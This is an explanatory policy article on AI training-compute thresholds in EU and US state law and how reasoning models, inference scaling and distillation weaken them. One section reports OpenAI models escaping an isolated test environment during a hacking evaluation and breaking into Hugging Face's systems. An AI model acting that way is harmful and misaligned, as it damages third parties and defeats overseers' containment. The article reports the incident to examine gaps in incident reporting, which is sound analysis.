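# Training-compute thresholds in AI policy after reasoning models

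## What do the training-compute thresholds require, and why was training compute chosen?

A training-compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a law places duties on an AI model or the company behind it. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26, the figure that the US federal government adopted in 2023 and later abandoned. These lawmakers chose training compute because they wanted to single out the few most capable models without examining every model on the market, and for years it had been a fair guide to what a model could do. It has become a poorer guide since 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and much of their ability comes from something other than the first, large training run.

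### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) performed during training. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is easily confused with chip speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip running at its peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, performing 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 chips, and more in practice because chips rarely run at their peak.

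Developers use this compute in stages. In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage, a model with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Reasoning models get much of their skill from post-training. Inference compute is separate from training compute. The finished model uses it each time somebody runs the model, and the amount grows with the length of the answer. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before replying uses roughly a hundred times as much as one that replies in 200.

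For pretraining there is a handy rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training compute can be estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which took 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 130 times higher. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Developers can also estimate compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they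 achieved. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%.

### The rules side by side

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set the American threshold at 10^26 operations. According to Heim and Koessler, a company that trained a model with more than that had to tell the government, report how it protected the model's weights (the trained parameters), and share the results of red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a model do harm). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then the EU AI Act was law, and its *Article 51* set out which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". After the revocation, American states turned to their own legislation, first with *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), then with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's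 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Training that counts | Inference for users | Status, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | All compute that builds capability before deployment, including synthetic data and fine-tuning | Not counted | Duties apply since August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
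| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Notify the government; report on security; share red-teaming results | Training, with no list of stages | Not counted | Revoked January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports; above $500 million revenue, also a public safety framework and risk assessments | Original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Not counted | In force since January 2026 |
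| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 operations | As in California, with faster incident reports | As in California | Not counted | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 operations | As in California, with faster incident reports and a yearly outside audit for large developers | As in California | Not counted | In force from 1 January 2027; many duties from 2028 |

### The European presumption

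Article 51 of the EU AI Act is aimed at models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Crossing 10^25 FLOP of training compute creates only a presumption that a model has them. The provider (roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the European market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. Because companies budget compute for a large run in advance, a provider can know this before training starts.

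Along with the notification, the provider may try to rebut the presumption. It bears the burden of proving that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk, and the evidence is typically benchmark results or forecasts of them. The European Commission does not accept the argument that safety measures have already made the model harmless. Such measures count towards meeting the duties, but the model stays in the regulated class. The duties also continue while the Commission decides. But the "most advanced" standard changes as models improve, and the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, so a model just above 10^25 FLOP should have an easier case as the frontier advances.

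The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. As algorithms and hardware improve, it can adjust the threshold or add benchmarks through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. On paper, Article 51 therefore provides a way to correct each kind of error that the threshold can produce.

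For reasoning models, it matters a good deal which compute counts toward the total. A recital of the Act (an explanatory passage before the articles) extends cumulative training compute to all activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines turned this into a working rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines do not list the practice attempts of reinforcement learning separately, but the rule seems to cover them, since the model learns from them.

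The exclusions are just as telling. A developer may leave out:

- compute for synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red-teaming
- failed experiments and exploratory research, where only the staff learned something
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's attempts
- the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one

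A small model can learn much from the outputs of a model that took far more compute to train. The small model's total includes the compute used to generate those outputs, but not the compute used to train the larger model. It also excludes inference for users, because it covers only compute used to enhance the model before deployment.

The European Commission treats somebody who modifies another provider's model as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP of further training. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The Commission generally regards a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose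 if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP. Anyone who exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the full systemic-risk duties. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a larger model, and it conceded that few modifications would currently qualify.

The one-third test leaves a gap. A company could take another developer's model, knowing it was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and use another 2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. The total would exceed 10^25, but the addition would be only 22% of the original compute, so under this criterion nobody would become the provider of a model above the threshold. If the original developer had done the same training, the total would have counted toward the threshold, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model as part of one lifecycle.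 The criterion is only indicative, and the guidelines do not bind providers or courts, though the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

The main change in 2026 was enforcement. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Under the Act, the higher of the two sums applies. In late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. An internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April experts and EU governments had urged an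 update and tens of further models were about to cross the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to a change, as Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. In July the European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but the regulation's stated subject is simpler implementation.

### The American state laws

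California defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model, so post-training counts. Unlike the European rule, the definition doesn't mention synthetic data, and it doesn't mention inference either. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to continue beyond the threshold.

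Every frontier developer has fairly light duties. It must publish a transparency report with each new model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It must not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Heavier duties apply only to frontier developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. They must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

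California's law has no counterpart to the European rebuttal or designation, so it covers harmless models above 10^26 and excludes dangerous ones below it. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature, whereas the European Commission can amend its own threshold.

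New York's original law was broader. It applied to models above 10^26 operations whose compute cost more than $100 million, and to models distilled from them at a cost above $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended law drops the cost test and the rule for distilled models, and copies California's definition almost word for word. Governor Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

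Illinois's law, signed on 6 July 2026, uses the same threshold and counts compute the same way. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits. Large developers must commission an audit every year from 2028.

These laws reach far beyond three states, because they cover any developer whose models are available in those states. Only a handful of models exceed the 10^26 threshold so far. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites analysts who expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. No federal threshold has replaced the one in Biden's order. The Trump administration's voluntary scheme for frontier models leaves the choice of a compute figure to the director of the National Security Agency.

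### Why lawmakers chose training compute

The argument for training compute starts from scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls in a regular way as developers use more compute in pretraining. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on real tasks. A more capable model can do more harm if misused, and more people will rely on it, so its failures matter more. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds on this basis, but they acknowledge that each step from compute to risk is imprecise, which makes compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

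Policymakers chose training compute mostly because the better proxies arrive too late or cost too much to measure. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, but a developer can estimate training compute from its plans and have safeguards, such as strong protection against theft, in place during training. The estimate costs little, and cloud companies that rent out the chips can help check it without seeing the model's design or data. Training compute is also fairly hard to game. A developer might tune a model to do badly on a particular benchmark while leaving its real abilities intact, but with a given algorithm, cutting training compute produces a weaker model.

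Compute also rises with the money spent on training, so a threshold can spare small developers. On Heim and Koessler's rather optimistic assumption about rental prices, the chips for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26. University groups and most start-ups do not spend that much on a single run. But the computation that a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually comes to cover smaller firms.

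Heim and Koessler propose using training compute as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. The results of model evaluations and risk assessments, rather than the amount of compute, would then determine which safeguards a developer needs. Other fields of regulation use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to decide which online platforms must assess their systemic risks, and the US Environmental Protection Agency checks the concentration of a contaminant before it orders a full study. On this view, the cruder the measure, the lighter and more reversible the duties it triggers should be.

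The enacted laws mostly follow this design. Above the threshold, the EU requires evaluation and risk assessment, and California requires large developers to define for themselves which capabilities would be dangerous and test for them. These checks will show if a model above the threshold is harmless. But a dangerous model below the threshold won't be checked unless a regulator has the power to bring it under the rules, as the European Commission does and California's agencies do not.

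Lawmakers counted compute used after pretraining, against the advice of Heim and Koessler, who wanted to count pretraining only. They gave three reasons. First, scaling laws describe pretraining, so there is no empirical basis for adding later stages to the total. Second, fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Third, developers would have to measure again after every small update. The second reason is weaker now, because reinforcement learning for reasoning can take far more compute than the fine-tuning they had in mind. The first is still a serious objection, because an operation used for reinforcement learning may not add the same capability as one used for pretraining, yet the legal thresholds count them equally. In 2024, Heim and Koessler already cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could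 raise capability by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker objected to compute thresholds in 2024, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, so training compute is a doubtful proxy and any threshold may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked what thresholds are for and had misdescribed the regulations that use them. Their reply is a reasonable defence of thresholds as a first filter, which can tolerate a good deal of noise, but a weaker answer to the charge of instability. Heim and Koessler accepted that better algorithms would let increasingly capable models fit under a fixed threshold, and that pretraining might one day matter less to what a model can do. Unlike Hooker, they expected these changes to be gradual enough to give regulators time to adjust. The first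 reasoning models appeared within months of both papers, and they could produce better answers by using more inference compute, which none of these thresholds counts.

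## Can a model below the threshold match one above it?

A model below a training-compute threshold can match one above it on some tasks, and developers can achieve this in three ways. They can let the model use more inference compute on each answer, which no threshold in force counts. They can use post-training that adds more capability per operation than pretraining does. The EU and the American states count those operations but give them the same weight as any others. Developers can also find better algorithms, so that the whole training run needs fewer operations to reach the same capability. Reasoning models use all three methods, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

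The size of the effect matters more than its existence. A first filter can tolerate an error of a factor of two or three. With an error of a factor of 100, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would match one at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, though neither Europe nor California would single it out by its compute.

### Ord's argument

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the effect could be at least that large. He started from reports in late 2024 that the leading companies were getting only modest gains from scaling up pretraining far beyond GPT-4, perhaps because they were running out of good training data. OpenAI had also published charts showing that o1, its first reasoning model, scored higher on a difficult mathematics test with more reinforcement learning and with more inference compute per problem. If developers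 put most of their additional compute into inference, capability would keep rising while the legal threshold stayed the same.

Older research gave Ord a rate of exchange. Using ten times as much inference compute often helped about as much as using 3 to 10 times as much pretraining compute, or 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude. Ord turned this into a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

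A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute gains the equivalent of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, so it should perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. A model at a tenth of the European threshold could therefore match one at ten times the American threshold.

A user can give a hard mathematics problem 1,000 times the normal inference compute and an easy question the normal amount, whereas a bigger model uses more compute on every question. Ord therefore expected the danger to come first from very large increases in inference compute on a few important tasks. Extra inference helps most where somebody can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time.

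Ord conceded that many techniques for using extra inference compute hit a plateau, beyond which more compute doesn't help. Giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference compute might waste most of it, and raising the plateau takes research. Ord thought companies were raising it quickly, though, and pointed to OpenAI's o3. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, o3 made use of about 10,000 times as much compute as the small reasoning model o1-mini. But the two are different models with different training, so the extra inference compute can't explain all of the increase in score from around 10% to 88%.

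### How much training can inference replace?

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much training compute a developer can save by using more compute for inference. The baseline is a "compute-optimal" model, one whose developer increases its size and training data in proportion. The compute such a model needs for inference grows roughly with the square root of its training compute. The paper estimates that raising inference compute by 2 to 3 orders of magnitude above this baseline usually saves about 2 orders of magnitude of training compute, after which performance on most tasks levels off. In mathematics and coding, 5 to 6 extra orders of magnitude of inference compute save 3 to 4 orders of magnitude of training compute.

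These estimates come from a 2023 study by Villalobos and David Atkinson. Pistillo and Villalobos illustrate them with published results on best-of-n sampling, in which a model produces many answers and some procedure picks the best. In one set of results, ten times as many samples improved performance as much as five times the training compute. In another, on a coding benchmark, 1,000 times the inference compute was worth more than 100 times the training compute. These experiments sampled ordinary models repeatedly, so they are only a rough guide to models that have learned to reason at length. On Pistillo and Villalobos's figures, Ord's jump from 10^24 to 10^27 would be possible in mathematics and coding, but on most other tasks it would reach only about 10^26.

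*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a direct reply to Ord, plots the benchmark scores of many models against the number of tokens they used. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, one group of models needed about 111,000 inference tokens, while models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the post as a fellow with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international agreement prohibiting training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The post doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's view.

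Ruiloba Portilla writes that 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference can make up for one order of magnitude less training compute. But the two token counts differ by a factor of about 14, which is closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude. The increase in operations may be smaller still, since models with less training compute tend to be smaller and perform fewer operations per token.

| Source | Extra inference | Training compute it replaces | Basis |
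| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ord | 10 times | About 5 times | Rule of thumb from older research |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times, then a plateau | 2023 study |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 2023 study, repeated sampling |
| Ruiloba Portilla | About 14 times, in tokens | 10 times | GPQA Diamond scores |

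So Ord and Ruiloba Portilla hardly differ on the rate. Ord's rule of thumb implies a rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude, the same figure as in the reply. They differ on how far inference can substitute for training. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns among the models from every half-year, and scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that a model's training compute limits how much inference can add, and that thresholds remain workable if they allow for the jump.

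The ceiling is probably real, but this evidence doesn't show how high it is. Most of the curves compare different models, and a model that used many tokens may have scored badly for other reasons. A benchmark score also has to flatten as it approaches 100%, regardless of how well the model would do on harder questions. The number of tokens at which scores peaked has also generally grown over time, as Ord predicted.

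A cleaner comparison in the same post is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model was trained with nine times as much compute. Ruiloba Portilla compared them at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and the larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, which tests AI agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more per token. Ruiloba Portilla's explanation is that extra inference favours the larger model on harder benchmarks. If that holds beyond these two models, catching up will be hardest for a small model on difficult, long tasks, which regulators have most reason to worry about.

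### What matching a larger model costs

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 10^11 parameters using 10^24 FLOP, and wants it to match a model trained with 10^26. At the expensive end of Pistillo and Villalobos's range, this takes 1,000 times the usual inference compute. If a usual answer is 1,000 tokens long, the model now generates a million tokens per answer. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so each answer costs:

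2 × 10^11 × 10^6 = 2 × 10^17 FLOP

Training the smaller model saved the developer about 10^26 FLOP (10^26 − 10^24). At 2 × 10^17 FLOP per answer, the smaller model uses up that saving after about 500 million answers. The larger model also needs compute to answer, but even with ten times the parameters it would use only about 2 × 10^15 FLOP for an answer of normal length, too little to change the result much. These numbers are illustrative and leave out some of the extra compute that models use on very long texts.

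Whether 500 million answers is a lot depends on the user. A group that wants 1,000 answers needs 2 × 10^20 FLOP, about what a single A100 chip performs in a week at its peak speed. For that group, the smaller model takes far less compute overall than the larger one. A service that gives 100 million answers a day would use up the savings in training compute in five days, and would continue to use about 100 times as much compute per answer as it would with the larger model. A company planning to serve the mass market therefore has a strong commercial reason to train the larger model and cross the threshold.

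Ord similarly concludes that heavy use of inference slows the spread of a new model. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. Stolen or freely available weights are also less useful if whoever runs them has to pay for that inference. This limits how widely a dangerous capability can spread at first, but it does much less to stop somebody who needs the capability only a few times. That is a problem for a law like California's, which defines catastrophic risk by the damage from a single incident.

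The price of inference is also falling fast. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, falls by a median factor of 73 a year. The estimates vary widely, and a different averaging method that excludes an outlier gives a factor of 27. At either rate, a small company could, within a year or two, afford an answer that only a well-funded laboratory can afford now.

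### Inference inside training

Everything so far concerns inference at deployment, when somebody uses the finished model. Ord treats inference during training as a separate case because the developer pays for it once. A developer can let a model reason at length, then train the next model on its best work. If this succeeds, the new model gives better answers without the long reasoning.

Ord's precedent is AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that DeepMind built in 2017. Its neural network suggested promising moves for a given board position. A search program then ran the network thousands of times to explore what might follow each move, and the combination played better than the network did alone. DeepMind trained the network to predict the combination's choices, attached the search to the improved network, and repeated the cycle. After 40 days the system stopped improving. With search, it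 was then rated 5,185, far above the best human players, who were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network still reached 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional.

Ord left open whether language models can improve in the same way. He listed several things that might go wrong, such as an early plateau or a need for ever larger models at each step. Ruiloba Portilla found only circumstantial evidence that companies were using this method. Developers have been making their models smaller than the compute-optimal size, which makes inference cheaper. A company would need cheap inference to generate training data on a large scale, but it would also want cheap inference if it were only serving customers.

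A threshold works better for this kind of inference than for the kind that happens after release. The EU's total includes compute used to generate private training data, so improving a model this way moves it towards 10^25 FLOP, though California's total may leave that compute out. Ord worried that a company could greatly improve its internal models this way before anybody outside knew about them. He thought it was perhaps more important that such training could bring forward the arrival of world-transforming AI.

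### Post-training that does more per operation

A computing operation used for reinforcement learning on reasoning can add much more capability than one used for pretraining. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing and AI, argued this in 2025 together with policy writers from Google DeepMind. They noted that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, so total training compute was a reasonable guide to capability.

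Their main example compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, the o1 reasoning model at a high setting. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, while o1-high scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute of GPT-4o's pretraining, and that using the same compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, so the comparison is partly guesswork. o1 also scores higher because it reasons for longer during the test, so the training doesn't explain the whole gain.

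A second case is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It scored 10% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, when reinforcement learning began, and 71% after 8,000 steps. According to Epoch AI, this training took a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model. A developer that had used 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pretraining could use a fifth more on reinforcement learning and finish at 9.6 × 10^24, just below the European threshold, with a model far better at mathematics.

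These gains are much larger than people expected from older kinds of fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a result in which fine-tuning with 14.4% of the original training compute improved performance by only about 2%. The measures differ, but the contrast helps explain why fine-tuning once seemed to matter little for thresholds.

Ruiloba Portilla reports that early reasoning models had a compute-equivalent gain of about ten on GPQA, MATH and a mock version of AIME, meaning that a model of similar scale without reasoning would have needed about ten times the training compute to do as well. That figure is now mostly of historical interest, since models above the thresholds get reasoning training too. It still matters for a law that uses a fixed compute threshold to stand for a fixed level of danger, because a model can now reach that level with less training compute. It matters less for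 the European standard, which compares each model with the most advanced ones.

This gap may also narrow. Epoch AI reported that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- or fivefold a year. If developers have to keep increasing compute at that pace to get further gains, their models' total training compute will cross the thresholds anyway. The thresholds miss the most when a small amount of reasoning training greatly improves a model, as it did with the first reasoning models.

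Distillation is harder to deal with because most of the relevant compute was used to train another model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer who uses an existing model as a teacher can match it with as little as about a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI gives an older and more extreme example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. A company could therefore train a large model, keep it in-house and sell a student that stays below the threshold. Tools add capability without any training compute. For example, OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without them.

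### Better algorithms, and the Claude models of 2026

Better algorithms also weaken a threshold, but less conspicuously. Ord cites an estimate that training a GPT-4-level model was getting about four times cheaper each year through better algorithms and hardware together. Better chips make each operation cheaper, but only better algorithms reduce the number of operations. Epoch AI notes that if more efficient pretraining were the only change, policymakers could deal with it by updating the thresholds periodically.

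In early December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. This is the most direct evidence so far that a leading company's products can fall below the American threshold, though some of the models may have exceeded it, possibly including the strongest. McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress, which suggests that ordinary efficiency gains can undermine a fixed threshold even without the shift from training to inference that worried Ord. The disclosure doesn't show that such a shift has happened.

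The California Legislature acknowledged that SB 53 might need to be extended to smaller companies and models behind the frontier. But Anthropic, a large company at the frontier, now proposes a threshold of 10^25.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had escaped from an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability. California's SB 53 had been in force since January, but it did not require OpenAI to report the incident to the state, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

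Mission Local reported in September that an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services had told an August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The official meant the law's test for a reportable incident, not the compute threshold. That test covers a short list of events, such as death, physical injury, catastrophic harm and dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model outside an evaluation. The break-in caused no known deaths or injuries, and the models were undergoing an evaluation at the time.

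The definition of harm and the exclusion for evaluations were therefore enough to keep the incident outside the law, even with a lower compute threshold. The existing threshold would also have excluded the incident if the models involved had used less than 10^26 operations. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed and that it was unclear whether anybody was complying. In November the state proposed broader incident reporting, among other changes, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

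European law might not have done much better. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the EU's reporting requirement for serious incidents also has important limitations, and urges regulators to interpret the Act in light of its purpose so that similar incidents don't go unreported.

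## What could regulators count or measure instead?

Regulators can keep a compute threshold and either count more operations towards it or change the figure. They can also replace compute with company size, test results, or a measure of how well a model predicts text. Inference is the biggest problem for all of these options, because it is the only input that a developer may no longer control after release.

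### Counting more of the training

The most detailed scheme for counting training compute comes from an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025) recommends an "inclusionary-by-default" count, which includes every operation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters, at any stage, unless it meets clear criteria for exclusion. Developers then can't lower the count by moving work from pretraining to a later stage. To check the totals, regulators could compare an estimate based on hardware use with one based on the model's size and training data, protect whistleblowers and monitor large computing clusters.

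In 2024, Heim had advised counting only pretraining. He is one of the study's authors, though no author necessarily agrees with everything in it. Erben and colleagues admit that they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier. Reasoning models had only just appeared, and DeepSeek was the only developer to have published much about how it trained them.

For reinforcement learning and synthetic data, the choice of what to count can change the total several times over. Suppose a model writes ten solutions to each problem and the developer trains it on the best one. Writing takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and learning from a token takes about 6. The model writes ten tokens for every token it learns from, so the full cost per learned token is:

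10 × 2 + 6 = 26 FLOP per parameter

A developer that counted only the learning would report 6, less than a quarter of the real figure.

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry statement in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to leave synthetic data out of the count altogether. It argued that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset in the final training run and cannot isolate the compute behind the portion they keep. This is a fair objection to an exact count, but the Commission's rule avoids the problem by counting discarded samples too. The developer needs to know only roughly how many tokens it generated and how large the generating model was. The compute is harder to allocate when a company reuses a dataset for several models.

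The same statement warned that a cumulative total could discourage small safety improvements, since a developer whose model is just below the threshold might skip a modification that would push the model over it. This could happen, but only with the few models that finish very close to the threshold.

A bigger problem is that even a complete count of training compute can miss a very capable model. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1, took only about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*. That is about a third of the European threshold.

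### Adding inference to the total

Ord's rule of thumb for comparing training with inference could become a legal measure. A regulator would give each model a score:

score = log₁₀(training compute) + 0.7 × log₁₀(inference multiple)

The inference multiple is the compute the model uses per answer, divided by the usual amount. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP and run normally scores 25, and a law could attach duties to any score above 25 or 26. A logarithmic score is suitable because a model's accuracy tends to rise by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) also derives this pattern from a mathematical model of reasoning.

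The weight of 0.7 is much shakier. Ord took it from research that put the value between 0.5 and 1, and the best way to use inference depends on the difficulty of the task and the ability of the model. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the choice of weight makes a large difference:

| Weight on inference | Inference multiple needed to score 25 | Inference multiple needed to score 26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
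| 0.5 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.7 | 27 times | 720 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |

Even with the right weight, it isn't clear which inference figure to enter. The training total is fixed once training ends, but users choose the amount of inference after release, one question at a time, so there is no final total. The same model might score 24 when it translates a letter and 27 when it works on a proof. Ord objected to a combined threshold for this reason. He argued that current laws are meant to identify dangerous objects, while a combined threshold would regulate dangerous uses of objects, which is harder.

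Adding up all the inference a model ever performs doesn't help either. A chatbot that answers billions of simple questions would build up an enormous total without doing anything difficult. Even before reasoning models, inference made up 60% of Google's machine-learning energy use between 2019 and 2021, as Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note. A lifetime total mostly measures popularity, which may deserve attention for other reasons, but it is a poor measure of what the model can do.

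Caparelli Piochi proposes instead that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for a single call to the model. Auditors could check the declaration against signed technical specifications and logs. This gives the regulator a number before release, but it works only where the developer runs the model itself, since anyone who downloads a model's weights can set any budget. A limit per call also doesn't limit a whole task, because an AI agent may call the model hundreds of times to finish one job.

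### Ord's two-part threshold

Ord suggested a different fix that doesn't require measuring inference. A law could cover every model pretrained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and any model above a lower pretraining threshold, such as 10^24, whose post-training lets it benefit from large amounts of inference. Both conditions depend on facts the developer knows before release. The rule would cover DeepSeek-R1, provided most of its compute went into pretraining.

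Ord objected that the rule is more complicated and less clear-cut. Somebody has to decide which post-training qualifies. The condition also excludes fewer models than it would have in early 2025, because reasoning training has since become routine, so a law of this kind might now amount to a plain threshold of 10^24. At the chip prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of that size costs about $700,000, so the law would cover many small companies and some universities.

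### Reports from cloud providers

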